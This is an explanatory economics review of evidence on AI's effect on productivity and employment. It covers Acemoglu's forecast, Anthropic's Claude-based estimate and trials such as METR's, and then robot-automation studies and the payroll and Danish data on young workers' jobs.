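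One of their changes concerns the same support agents, who were 14 percent more productive in their first month with the AI assistant but about 25 percent more productive after three months. Replacing 14 with 25 in Acemoglu's average raises his estimate only from 0.66 to 0.8 percent over the decade. Most of the tenfold difference between their median and his figure therefore probably comes from the exposed and profitable shares. In the op-ed *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call the median a lower bound because it leaves out AI's potential to automate the production of new ideas.

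The Congressional Budget Office's forecast is close to the sober end. According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, the office assumed in February 2026 that AI would make TFP grow about 0.1 percentage points a year faster over the next decade.

### An estimate from conversations with Claude

In 2025, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic instead used real conversations in which people worked with Claude, and the company repeated the exercise in January 2026. For each task, Claude estimated how many hours a professional would need without AI and how many minutes the user had spent working with Claude. The typical estimated speed-up was nine to twelve times, which implies that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

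*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari 2026) compares Anthropic's estimate with Acemoglu's. The two cover a similar share of the wage bill, 18 to 20 percent, and Adhikari attributes the whole gap to the time saved per task. But his list of inputs shows another large difference. Anthropic's economists drop Acemoglu's 23 percent filter, because people who use Claude for a task have presumably decided that it is worth it. Dropping the filter makes the result more than four times as large. It also means assuming that if some workers find Claude worthwhile for a task, everybody who does that task will.

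The two teams also calculate the gain differently. Acemoglu multiplies by the share of time saved, which can't exceed 100 percent, while Anthropic's economists multiply by the natural logarithm of the speed-up. A tenfold speed-up saves 90 percent of the time, 3.3 times Acemoglu's 27 percent, but its logarithm is 2.3, or 8.5 times his figure. The logarithm is correct if σ is 1 and overstates the gain if σ is lower. When Anthropic's economists allowed for bottlenecks and for tasks at which Claude fails, their estimate fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

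The economists' decision to count only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the data matters as much as any of these. They set this limit to keep out rare tasks with unreliable estimates. Without it, the result would be about 5 points a year.

### What the early experiments measured

Forecasters disagree most about how much time AI saves, with estimates ranging from 27 percent in Acemoglu's average to about 90 percent in the Claude data. The experiments behind the lower figure tested models from 2022 and 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

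Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals 20- to 30-minute writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and short reports. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They finished 40 percent faster, and graders who didn't know who had used AI scored their work 18 percent higher. Acemoglu left the gain in quality out of his estimate.

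Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 to 15 percent more issues per hour. The least experienced gained 30 to 35 percent, while the best gained almost nothing and in some cases did slightly worse work.

In the programming experiment that Acemoglu used only as a check, Sida Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to build a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, finished 55.8 percent faster. Acemoglu thought this result was a poor guide to other work because the tool had been trained on a lot of code for this kind of job.

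Later trials in real workplaces found effects both above and below 27 percent. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) summarises several. In three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, those with an AI tool completed 26 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes), but the share of attempts to build the software that succeeded fell by 5.5 points. At Google, developers using AI spent 21 percent less time on each task. A trial of an AI adviser with 640 small-business owners in Kenya found no average effect on revenue or profit, but owners who were already doing well gained about 15 percent, while those doing badly lost 8 to 10 percent.

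In the largest recent trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast-cancer screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it. The saving applies to one step of the work, but it came in normal clinical use.

### Developers who were slower and felt faster

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the trial that sceptics cite most often. In 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24 percent faster, and after the study they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

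Sixteen people are too few to settle how AI affects programmers in general, and because these sixteen knew their projects very well, AI could help them less. Their misjudgement is the more important result, because if people can't tell whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them are weak evidence, and so are forecasts based on those surveys.

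METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but by early 2026 its researchers considered the results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the results understated its value. The researchers thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but they couldn't say by how much.

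### Checking, choosing and guessing

Checking the work explains how a fast tool can make people slower. The expected time for a task with AI is roughly

time to instruct + time to check + (chance of failure × time to do it by hand)

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. If writing instructions for the AI takes 5 minutes, checking its work takes 10, and one result in four is unusable and must be redone by hand, the expected time is 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 minutes, half the original. If instructions take 15 minutes, checking takes 20, and half of the results are unusable, the expected time is 15 + 20 + 30 = 65 minutes, longer than without AI. The model's writing speed makes almost no difference to either total. A more reliable model would make a large difference, because people would have less to redo and could check less closely.

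People who trust the results too much make errors instead of losing time. Imas describes an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, they were 25 percent faster and graders rated their work 40 percent better. On a task that the model handled badly, they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without AI.

Another weakness of conversation logs is that they show only the tasks for which people chose AI. Suppose an analyst has ten one-hour reports to write, and AI can cut two routine ones to six minutes each but can't help with the other eight. If she uses it for those two, the log shows a tenfold speed-up, although her total time falls by only 18 percent. O*NET lists all ten reports as one task, so a forecaster who applies the tenfold speed-up to the whole task overstates the gain several times over. Selection had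 the opposite effect in METR's second trial, because the developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment.

Finally, both times in the Claude data are Claude's guesses. It has never watched the professional do the task by hand, and the transcript doesn't show what the user does afterwards, such as correcting the draft or throwing it away. The logarithm reduces the effect of errors in these guesses. If a tenfold speed-up is really fivefold, the estimated gain falls by only 30 percent. But if the true saving is the 27 percent from the early experiments, the gain falls by 86 percent. Large randomised trials of current models, on tasks from people's own jobs, would settle the matter, but researchers have run very few.

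### Firms and national statistics

If AI already saved most of the time on a fifth of all work, firms should have started to notice. For *The Impact of AI on Productivity* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 80 percent said AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average. That is more than Acemoglu expects in ten years, but the gain per year is only about a third of what Goldman forecasts.

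Imas offers several reasons why productivity gains in experiments may not carry over to whole firms. Developers who write code twice as fast still wait for colleagues to review it. Workers choose whether and how to use AI, and only 36 percent of those in one survey felt properly trained. Firms may also be early in a "productivity J-curve", when they put time and money into training and reorganisation. Official statistics count this time and money but not the future benefits, so measured productivity falls before it rises.

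Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a futures-trading firm, make a related distinction between giving workers AI tools and redesigning the work around them. They think most firms have only provided the tools. In their model, AI adds about $1.5 trillion to American output within five years, or roughly 5 percent of GDP, which is closer to Goldman's pace than to Acemoglu's.

A study of more than 12,000 European firms is more encouraging than the executives' survey. It found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average, without job losses in the short run. The data run from 2019 to 2024, so much of the AI the firms used was older than ChatGPT.

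By the end of 2025, American labour productivity was 2.2 percent above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, and it had grown 2.8 percent in the latest year. Jason Furman, an economist who had doubted that AI was visible in such data, now thinks it may be contributing. If AI caused a little more than half of that 2.2 percent gap, Acemoglu's forecast for the whole decade would already have come true. But nobody can yet isolate AI's share, and the same six years include a pandemic and a reshuffling of the labour market.

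### Better AI, new products and faster science

Many economists object more to what Acemoglu leaves out than to his numbers. In his model, AI can raise productivity by automating tasks, helping workers with tasks they still do, making already automated tasks cheaper, and creating new tasks and products. His estimate covers only automation and help for workers. He also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up science, because he considers large advances of this kind unlikely within ten years.

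Acemoglu leaves out tasks that machines already do because, he argues, generative AI affects different work from earlier software and robots. That is a fair description of chatbots, but he also applies his estimate to AI in general, and AI that improves fraud detection or robot control does make existing automation cheaper.

He gives a longer defense of leaving out new tasks. They are hard to measure, and he thinks the industry is focusing on automation and selling advertising instead. He adds that some new products do harm. In one experiment, students would have paid an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but also $19 a month to get everyone they knew off the platforms. Acemoglu calculates that if AI led to new products of this kind worth 2 percent of GDP, they would lower welfare by 0.72 percent even as measured GDP rose. This is a good reason not to equate GDP with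 welfare, but it is weak evidence about how much GDP will grow or whether useful new products will outnumber harmful ones.

Faster science matters most over longer periods, because it could raise the growth rate itself. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity until everyone had one, and then its contribution to growth ended. The dynamo kept leading to further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive.

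Cunningham describes an earlier forecast by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek that includes both kinds of gain. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and their work is 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent. With ordinary growth of 1.5 percent a year, the economy would then be about 59 percent larger after twenty years. If AI also adds one percentage point a year to growth through faster innovation, the economy nearly doubles in that time. Whether AI can speed up research that much is a separate dispute.

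The simplest omission from Acemoglu's estimate is improvement in AI. He took his time savings from models that were already out of date when the paper appeared, and held those savings fixed until the 2030s. He replies that cheaper computing doesn't make AI proportionally cheaper to use, because firms also need data and programmers. This reply addresses cost but not improvements in what models can do.

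Acemoglu's position has changed little since. In a June 2026 interview (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*), he expected a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. He said that very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. He doubts AGI is near, because current models do badly at work that depends on context and judgement.

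Under Acemoglu's formula, AI could produce a gain as large as the one Goldman Sachs forecast without being AGI. If AI could help with half of all work, firms found it worthwhile for 60 percent of that, and it saved 60 percent of the labour where they used it, TFP would rise by about 9.6 percent and labour productivity by about 17 percent. The other 70 percent of the economy's work would stay as it is today.

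## Do robots destroy jobs? Local losses and national totals

Productivity forecasts don't cover what happens to people whose tasks a machine takes over. AI is too new for economists to have studied this for long, but they have decades of data on industrial robots, the reprogrammable machines that weld, paint and assemble in factories without an operator. The results of the best-known studies differ. In American regions, each new robot seems to remove about six jobs. In German regions, robots remove factory jobs, but services add about as many. A study of 17 countries found no clear effect on total employment.

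### Six jobs per robot, or none

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they predicted each zone's increase from figures for 19 industries. If a tenth of a zone's workers made cars, for example, and carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers, the car industry alone would add 2 robots per thousand workers to the zone's predicted increase.

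An industry may buy robots because it is already in trouble, and a simple comparison would then count job losses from that trouble as effects of the robots. To avoid this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used only the part of American robot adoption that they could predict from adoption in five European countries that were ahead in robotics.

The United States added about one robot per thousand workers in this period. In a zone with that increase, the share of people in work ended up 0.39 percentage points lower, and wages 0.77 percent lower, than in a zone that added no robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and building firms that lost customers when factory pay fell. Before 1990, the zones that later got the most robots had followed the same trends as the others, and leaving out Detroit doesn't change the result. Extending the data to 2014 made the employment loss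 40 percent smaller and the wage loss 40 percent larger, perhaps because lower pay had brought some of the jobs back.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applies the same method to 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014. Each robot removed about 1.7 factory jobs but added about 2 other jobs in the region, mostly at firms that sell services to other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security. The net effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Using the larger of the paper's two standard errors, it could be anywhere from a loss of four jobs per robot to a gain of nearly five, a range that still excludes the American loss of six.

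Both studies compared regions in the same way, so the basic method can't explain why their results differ. German factory job losses were concentrated in regions with weaker unions. The new service jobs came mainly from robots in the car industry, perhaps because German carmakers could sell their extra output abroad. In the United States, local services shrank along with the factories.

Robots also affected particular groups in regions where total employment did not change. German factories hired fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead. Workers already in the factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new and better-paid role, but those who had to leave lost a lot of income.

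In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots raised labour productivity growth by 0.36 or 0.37 percentage points a year, depending on the version of the paper. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it did. In their Robohub summary, *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, they add that middle-skilled workers also lost some hours and that high-skilled workers were not significantly affected.

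### Firms that buy robots grow, and their rivals shrink

Robots appear to create jobs at the individual firms that adopt them. VoxEU's *Robots and firms* describes a study by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2016. Firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their workforce by more than 50 percent over the next 18 years, while firms that never used robots cut theirs by more than 20 percent. The adopters were larger and more productive to begin with, so this gap overstates the robots' effect. After correcting for that, the researchers estimated that adopting robots raised a firm's employment by around 10 percent.

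Studies of other countries also found gains. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found a gain of 4 percent at Dutch firms, *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found 10.9 percent in France, and *Robots and Work* found 15 percent at American plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022.

In all four countries, competitors without robots lost jobs. A firm with robots can lower its prices and take customers from its rivals, which then need fewer workers. In Spain, firms without robots lost 10 percent of their jobs when robot users' share of their industry's sales rose from zero to half.

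The French study added up both effects. Only 1 percent of manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but they employed 20 percent of the industry's workers. The gain of 10.9 percent counts every firm equally. When the researchers gave large firms more weight and allowed for competition, employment at adopters grew by only 3.5 percent. Because adopters employed a fifth of the workforce, that growth added 0.7 percent to the industry's employment. Losses at competing firms took away 3.9 percent, for a net fall of 3.2 percent. In the American study of plants, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

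Neither total shows what happened in the whole economy. Cheaper French machine parts may help a French builder or baker hire workers, but the calculation for manufacturing leaves those jobs out.

Firm totals can also hide losses among a firm's own workers. At the Dutch firms that adopted robots, wages were 5.4 percent lower for workers in tasks that robots could take over and 3.4 percent higher for the rest. Much of this gap came from differences in who worked at these firms. Estimates that follow the same people over time show a loss of about 1 percent for the first group and a gain of 1.5 percent for the second.

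### What a comparison between two towns leaves out

Suppose a country consists of two towns of equal size, one that makes cars and one full of offices. The car town's factories install robots and lay off 1,000 workers. Cars become cheaper, so people in both towns have more to spend on restaurants, repairs and holidays, which creates jobs in both places. But the laid-off workers spend less, including at businesses in the office town.

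Nobody knows in advance how large these wider effects are, so the table includes several possible values. For simplicity, the values are the same in both towns.

| Wider effect on each town | Car town | Office town | Gap between the towns | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 jobs lost | −1,300 | −300 | 1,000 | −1,600 |
| None | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| 200 jobs gained | −800 | +200 | 1,000 | −600 |
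| 500 jobs gained | −500 | +500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 700 jobs gained | −300 | +700 | 1,000 | +400 |

An economist who compares the towns finds a gap of 1,000 jobs every time, even though the country loses 1,600 jobs in the top row and gains 400 in the bottom one. Real studies use hundreds of regions and fit an equation of this kind:

change in employment in a region = a + b × (new robots per worker in that region)

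The comparison estimates b, the *relative effect*. The term a includes any effect robots have on all regions equally, along with the effects of recessions, interest rates and everything else that affected the whole country. The *aggregate effect*, the change in the national total, is b times the average number of new robots per worker, plus the robots' part of a. Regional data can't show how much of a is due to robots.

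The studies can all be right, because robots can cost Detroit jobs relative to other places without reducing national employment by the same amount. Econlib (2017), an economics site, raised this objection when the American study first appeared, adding that workers who lose jobs in Detroit might find work in Texas. The objection also applies to reassuring results such as the German finding of no net loss, which shows only that regions with many robots did no worse than regions with few. Dauth and colleagues acknowledged this in slides for a 2018 talk, *Adjusting to Robots*, writing that they identify relative effects and that getting to aggregate effects "needs a model".

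Comparing firms can mislead in the opposite direction. If one carmaker hires 100 people because of its robots and its rival lays off 100 as a result, the comparison shows a difference of 200 jobs in favour of robots, although total employment has not changed. Firms without robots are a poor baseline when they are shrinking because their competitors use robots.

### From six jobs per robot to three

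If robots had no effects outside the areas that adopted them, the local estimate would apply to the whole country, and the 120,000 robots that the United States added would have eliminated 756,000 jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead estimated a national loss of about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. Nationally, the share of people in work falls by 0.2 points, compared with 0.39 locally, and wages fall by 0.42 percent, compared with 0.77. The paper's abstract gives only the national figures, soon after a sentence about commuting zones, so readers can easily mistake them for the local estimates.

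The smaller figure comes from a model of regions that trade with each other. In the model, robots in one region make the goods they produce cheaper everywhere and raise the incomes of people across the country who own robots and other capital. Both effects increase demand for workers in places that have no robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo took eight of the model's numbers from other evidence. They then chose the remaining two, which describe how strongly workers respond to wages and how easily firms can get more robots, so that the model reproduced their local estimates. Finally, they used it to calculate what happens when all regions change together. The step depends on several assumptions:

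- **Cost.** A robot does the work of three people and does a task for about 30 percent less than workers would. Larger savings would make goods cheaper and raise demand for labour by more.
- **Trade.** Buyers switch easily between the same kind of goods from different regions, with an elasticity of substitution of 5. Goods move between regions at no cost, so every household benefits from lower prices.
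- **Demand.** Households spend a quarter of their money on goods that regions trade and the rest on local services. The elasticity between the products of different industries is 1, so an industry that becomes cheaper sells more but keeps the same share of spending.
- **Labour supply.** Employment falls because people work less when wages fall, and the model needs a strong response of this kind to match the local results.

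The national estimate changes little when Acemoglu and Restrepo vary the main numbers within a range they consider reasonable. But their model includes trade only between American regions, so it cannot account for what may have happened in Germany, where carmakers could expand by exporting. It also leaves out new tasks that might appear as wages adjust. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national figure than about the local one.

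Even the national figure is small for a technology so often associated with mass unemployment, mainly because there were still few robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo also considered a consulting firm's scenario in which the world's stock of robots would quadruple by 2025. They calculated that this would lower the American employment share by 1 percentage point, almost exactly the 0.2 points multiplied by the scenario's 5.25 extra robots per thousand workers. They warn that the response may change once robots are widespread, which would make this multiplication invalid.

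### The same problem in studies of AI

Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the robot method to AI. Her data cover the same 722 commuting zones from 2010 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so "AI" here means older technologies such as machine vision, voice recognition and driverless warehouse vehicles. She predicted each zone's AI use from the share of firms in each industry that had adopted it, and used European adoption to filter out causes specific to the United States.

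The local results look as bad as those for robots. In a zone at the 75th percentile of AI use, the share of people in work fell by 1.25 percentage points more, and wages fell by 3 percent more, than in a zone at the 25th percentile. Manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill workers bore most of the loss.

Huang estimates the national effect with a model of trade between regions, in which firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI and then produce more cheaply. If one more firm in every thousand adopts AI, the national employment share changes by −0.20 to +0.15 percentage points and wages by −0.8 to +1.0 percent, depending on how much AI lowers costs. In her main case, AI lowers costs by 27 percent and the employment share rises by 0.14 points, although regions that use more AI still fall behind the others. In the case of so-so automation, where the savings are small, AI displaces more jobs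 than cheaper goods and higher incomes create.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. In the model, one more adopting firm per thousand raises national output by 2.3 to 5.5 percent. Hulten's theorem, which multiplies a producer's cost saving by its share of the economy, gives far less. If the additional adopters were of average size and cut their costs by 27 percent, output would rise by well under 0.1 percent, or by about 1 percent at most if they were twenty times the average size. Huang's estimate may reflect other things that AI-using regions have in common.

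Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, used official records for nearly all American employers to compare industries and states whose occupations are more or less exposed to AI. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in exposure, a typical difference in their data, raised output by 7 percent. Employment rose by 4 percent where AI probably needs a person to work with it, but did not change significantly where AI can do the tasks alone. Workers' share of the income from what they produced seems to have fallen.

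Johnston and Makridis describe these as aggregate effects, and the figures do cover more than single firms. If one Ohio insurer takes customers from another, the state's insurance total stays the same. But a state's insurers can also win customers from those elsewhere, and the 7 percent may include some of that business. Like the robot studies, this one measures how some parts of the economy did relative to others.

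Their results also hold when they control for changes that affect a whole state or a whole industry in a given year. These controls matter because the effects began in 2021, when companies were starting to buy AI tools and the economy was recovering from the pandemic. The controls remove much of the recovery's effect, which varied by state and industry, but they also remove some of the effects of AI that a national forecast should include. If AI led insurers in every state to cut 5 percent of their staff, the controls would treat the cut as a change in the insurance industry and leave it out of the estimate. Payroll studies of generative AI that compare occupations or firms have a similar limitation, and producing a national figure from any of them would again require a model with assumptions about costs, trade and demand.

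## Is AI taking young people's jobs? US payrolls against Danish records

Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, so economists look for its effects on jobs among young workers, where they should appear first. Employers who need less labour usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and people who have just finished their education depend on hiring. In the United States, Stanford economists found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations. In Denmark, two economists found that using chatbots has changed workers' pay and hours by 2 percent at most, and that employers who encourage chatbots have not cut their young staff. The American study compares occupations, while the Danish one compares users and employers, which explains only part of the disagreement.

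### Young workers in the ADP payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026. Their sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and divided them into quintiles. The least exposed quintile includes many cleaners, care workers and manual workers, and the most exposed includes software developers.

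The researchers found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the headline figure:

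0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

That is a shortfall of 19 percent. Older workers in the same occupations did not fall behind. For example, the number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10 percent.

### How many jobs is 19 percent?

A gap of this kind can arise without any fall in total employment. Suppose an exposed and a less exposed group of occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have worked in insurance offices become nursing assistants instead. The groups now employ 90 and 110. Since 90/110 is about 0.82, the exposed group is 18 percent behind, although 200 young people still have jobs. Each move counts twice because it shrinks the exposed group and enlarges the other.

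In the real figures, 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 were in the two quintiles most exposed to AI. That number later fell 11 percent to 51, while the number in the other quintiles rose from 43 to 47, leaving a total of 98. How many jobs AI removed depends on how many of these young people would have had jobs without it, which payroll records can't show.

| Assumed growth in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds without AI | Jobs lost to AI, per 100 young workers |
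|---|---|
| 10 percent, as in the less exposed occupations | 12 |
| 6 percent, as in the whole sample | 8 |
| −2 percent, as actually happened | 0 |

Reading the 19 percent as lost jobs, as in the top row, assumes that without AI exposed occupations would have grown as fast as the others, and that none of the others' growth came from young people who could not find office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the gap a descriptive fact and say they have not estimated how much of it AI caused.

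The table also shows why a large gap among young workers hardly affects the national total. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so even losing 12 out of every 100 jobs in this group would reduce total employment by only about 1 percent over three and a half years.

### The headline measure changed

The headline estimate in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* rose over a year from 13 percent to 16 percent (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) and then to 19 percent. The method also changed between the last two estimates.

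In the two earlier versions, the researchers controlled for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, so they counted only the additional losses in exposed jobs compared with other jobs at the same firm. The 19 percent figure has no such control. Under the new measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, compared with 13 percent under the old one, so it widened by four points, not six, in eleven months.

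The researchers prefer the simple ratio because it needs no modelling choices, but it also reflects any other reason exposed occupations might have done badly. The estimates with firm controls have become less robust. They changed more than the raw gap did when the team improved its matching of ADP's job codes to exposure ratings and filled in missing occupations. They still point to losses among exposed young workers, but their precision depends on which firms the sample includes.

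*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, also reports that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 once they control for firms. They concede that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. A 2024 start is more plausible for an effect of AI, since few firms could have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT within weeks of its release.

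### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

Since 2022, employers in the ADP sample have hired a smaller share of their workforce each year, and a smaller share of workers have left. The departure rate fell at least as much for young people in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed ones, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it. The two groups differ in hiring, where a gap opened after 2022.

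A small cut in hiring can quickly shrink a young age group, because people keep growing too old for it. Suppose a firm employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, hires 25 new 22-year-olds a year, and has 25 employees turn 26 each year. If it cuts hiring to 22 a year, after three and a half years it will have about 90 people in the age group without having dismissed anyone. That is close to the 11 percent decline in the data.

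Other evidence points to slower hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster.

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that young people's permanent hires in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively is not significantly different from employment elsewhere. A firm that goes from hiring and losing ten young people a year to hiring and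 losing seven keeps the same headcount, but three young people a year have to look elsewhere.

One exception is research on Californian unemployment claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees.

Pay has moved much less than employment. Base salaries grew at about the same rate in more and less exposed occupations, including among newly hired young people. But the payroll data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, and employers are often slow to cut salaries.

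### Danish workers and workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on who uses AI, which the American researchers lacked. They first circulated the study in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2024, with the help of Statistics Denmark, they sent survey invitations to 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, teachers, journalists and customer-support staff. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

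Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues who didn't use them, by about 9 percent where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4 percent where it didn't. But the same people had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers measured how the gap changed after November 2022, an approach called difference-in-differences. If users earned 9 percent more in 2022 and still earn 9 percent more in 2024, the estimated effect is zero.

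The estimated effects on pay and hours were all close to zero, with a margin of error that excludes average effects larger than 2 percent. This also held for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. When asked directly, 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

The survey results don't test whether AI keeps young people out of work, because the sample included only people who already had a job in one of the 11 occupations. The comparison between workplaces is more relevant to the dispute with the American study.

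Early-career employment has fallen in Denmark too, in software development, customer support, law and marketing. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the fall was no larger at workplaces that encourage chatbot use, about 43 percent of the total. Young workers' share of staff changed by less than a third of a percentage point relative to other workplaces, and total hours, hiring and departures did not differ either.

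They then calculated how much of the national decline AI could explain if the true effect were as bad as the margin of error allows. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.33 gives 0.14 percentage points. The early-career share of employment in these occupations fell by about 0.6 points, from about 8 percent. So encouraging chatbot use could explain at most about a quarter of the decline, and the best estimate is that it explains none.

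The ADP sample shows a gap of roughly 13 percent for 2024. If chatbots had cut young staff by that much at the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, the young share of staff there would have dropped from 8 to about 7 percent. That is three times the largest drop consistent with the Danish data, so a lack of data alone does not explain the Danish result.

The design probably understates AI's total effect because it compares workplaces with more chatbot use to workplaces with less, rather than none. Where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use but offered no tools or training, the figures were 76 and 18 percent.

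The comparison also can't detect effects shared by workplaces with and without chatbots. An employer who expects AI to do junior work next year may stop hiring now, before buying any software. If employers without chatbots do this as much as employers with them, the difference between the two stays at zero even as hiring of young people falls everywhere. The same problem made local robot studies a poor guide to national totals. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers are small, partly because 99.5 percent of non-users report no effect on their earnings. But they surveyed only non-users who had jobs. They themselves mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible reason for the national decline.

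The study did find one effect, on people changing occupation. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT came out, often into IT support or office work. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few users moved to change the average.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

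Several changes besides AI between 2020 and 2023 could have hurt young office workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the main alternative explanations by comparing the most and least AI-exposed quintiles of occupations while holding one occupational characteristic constant at a time. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the two quintiles for workers aged 22 to 25, using firms that were in the data from 2018.

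| Characteristic held constant | Gap in growth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Share of job adverts that offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

American interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates reduce hiring, and some researchers think this explains the weak demand for junior staff. But controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference, because the most sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked. However, the control relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect on software or finance. It also doesn't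 distinguish young workers from old ones.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis offer another explanation based on the business cycle. When firms hire little and dismiss few, people who need a first job suffer most. Exposed occupations often require a degree, so their new workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would hit this age group. But young people have also fallen behind in exposed occupations that don't require a degree, which this explanation alone would not account for.

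Technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and later cutbacks seem to explain little of the gap. It shrank only slightly when the researchers left out technology firms, and barely changed when they left out computer occupations. These results also weaken the case that the gap came from a 2022 change in American tax law that stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately.

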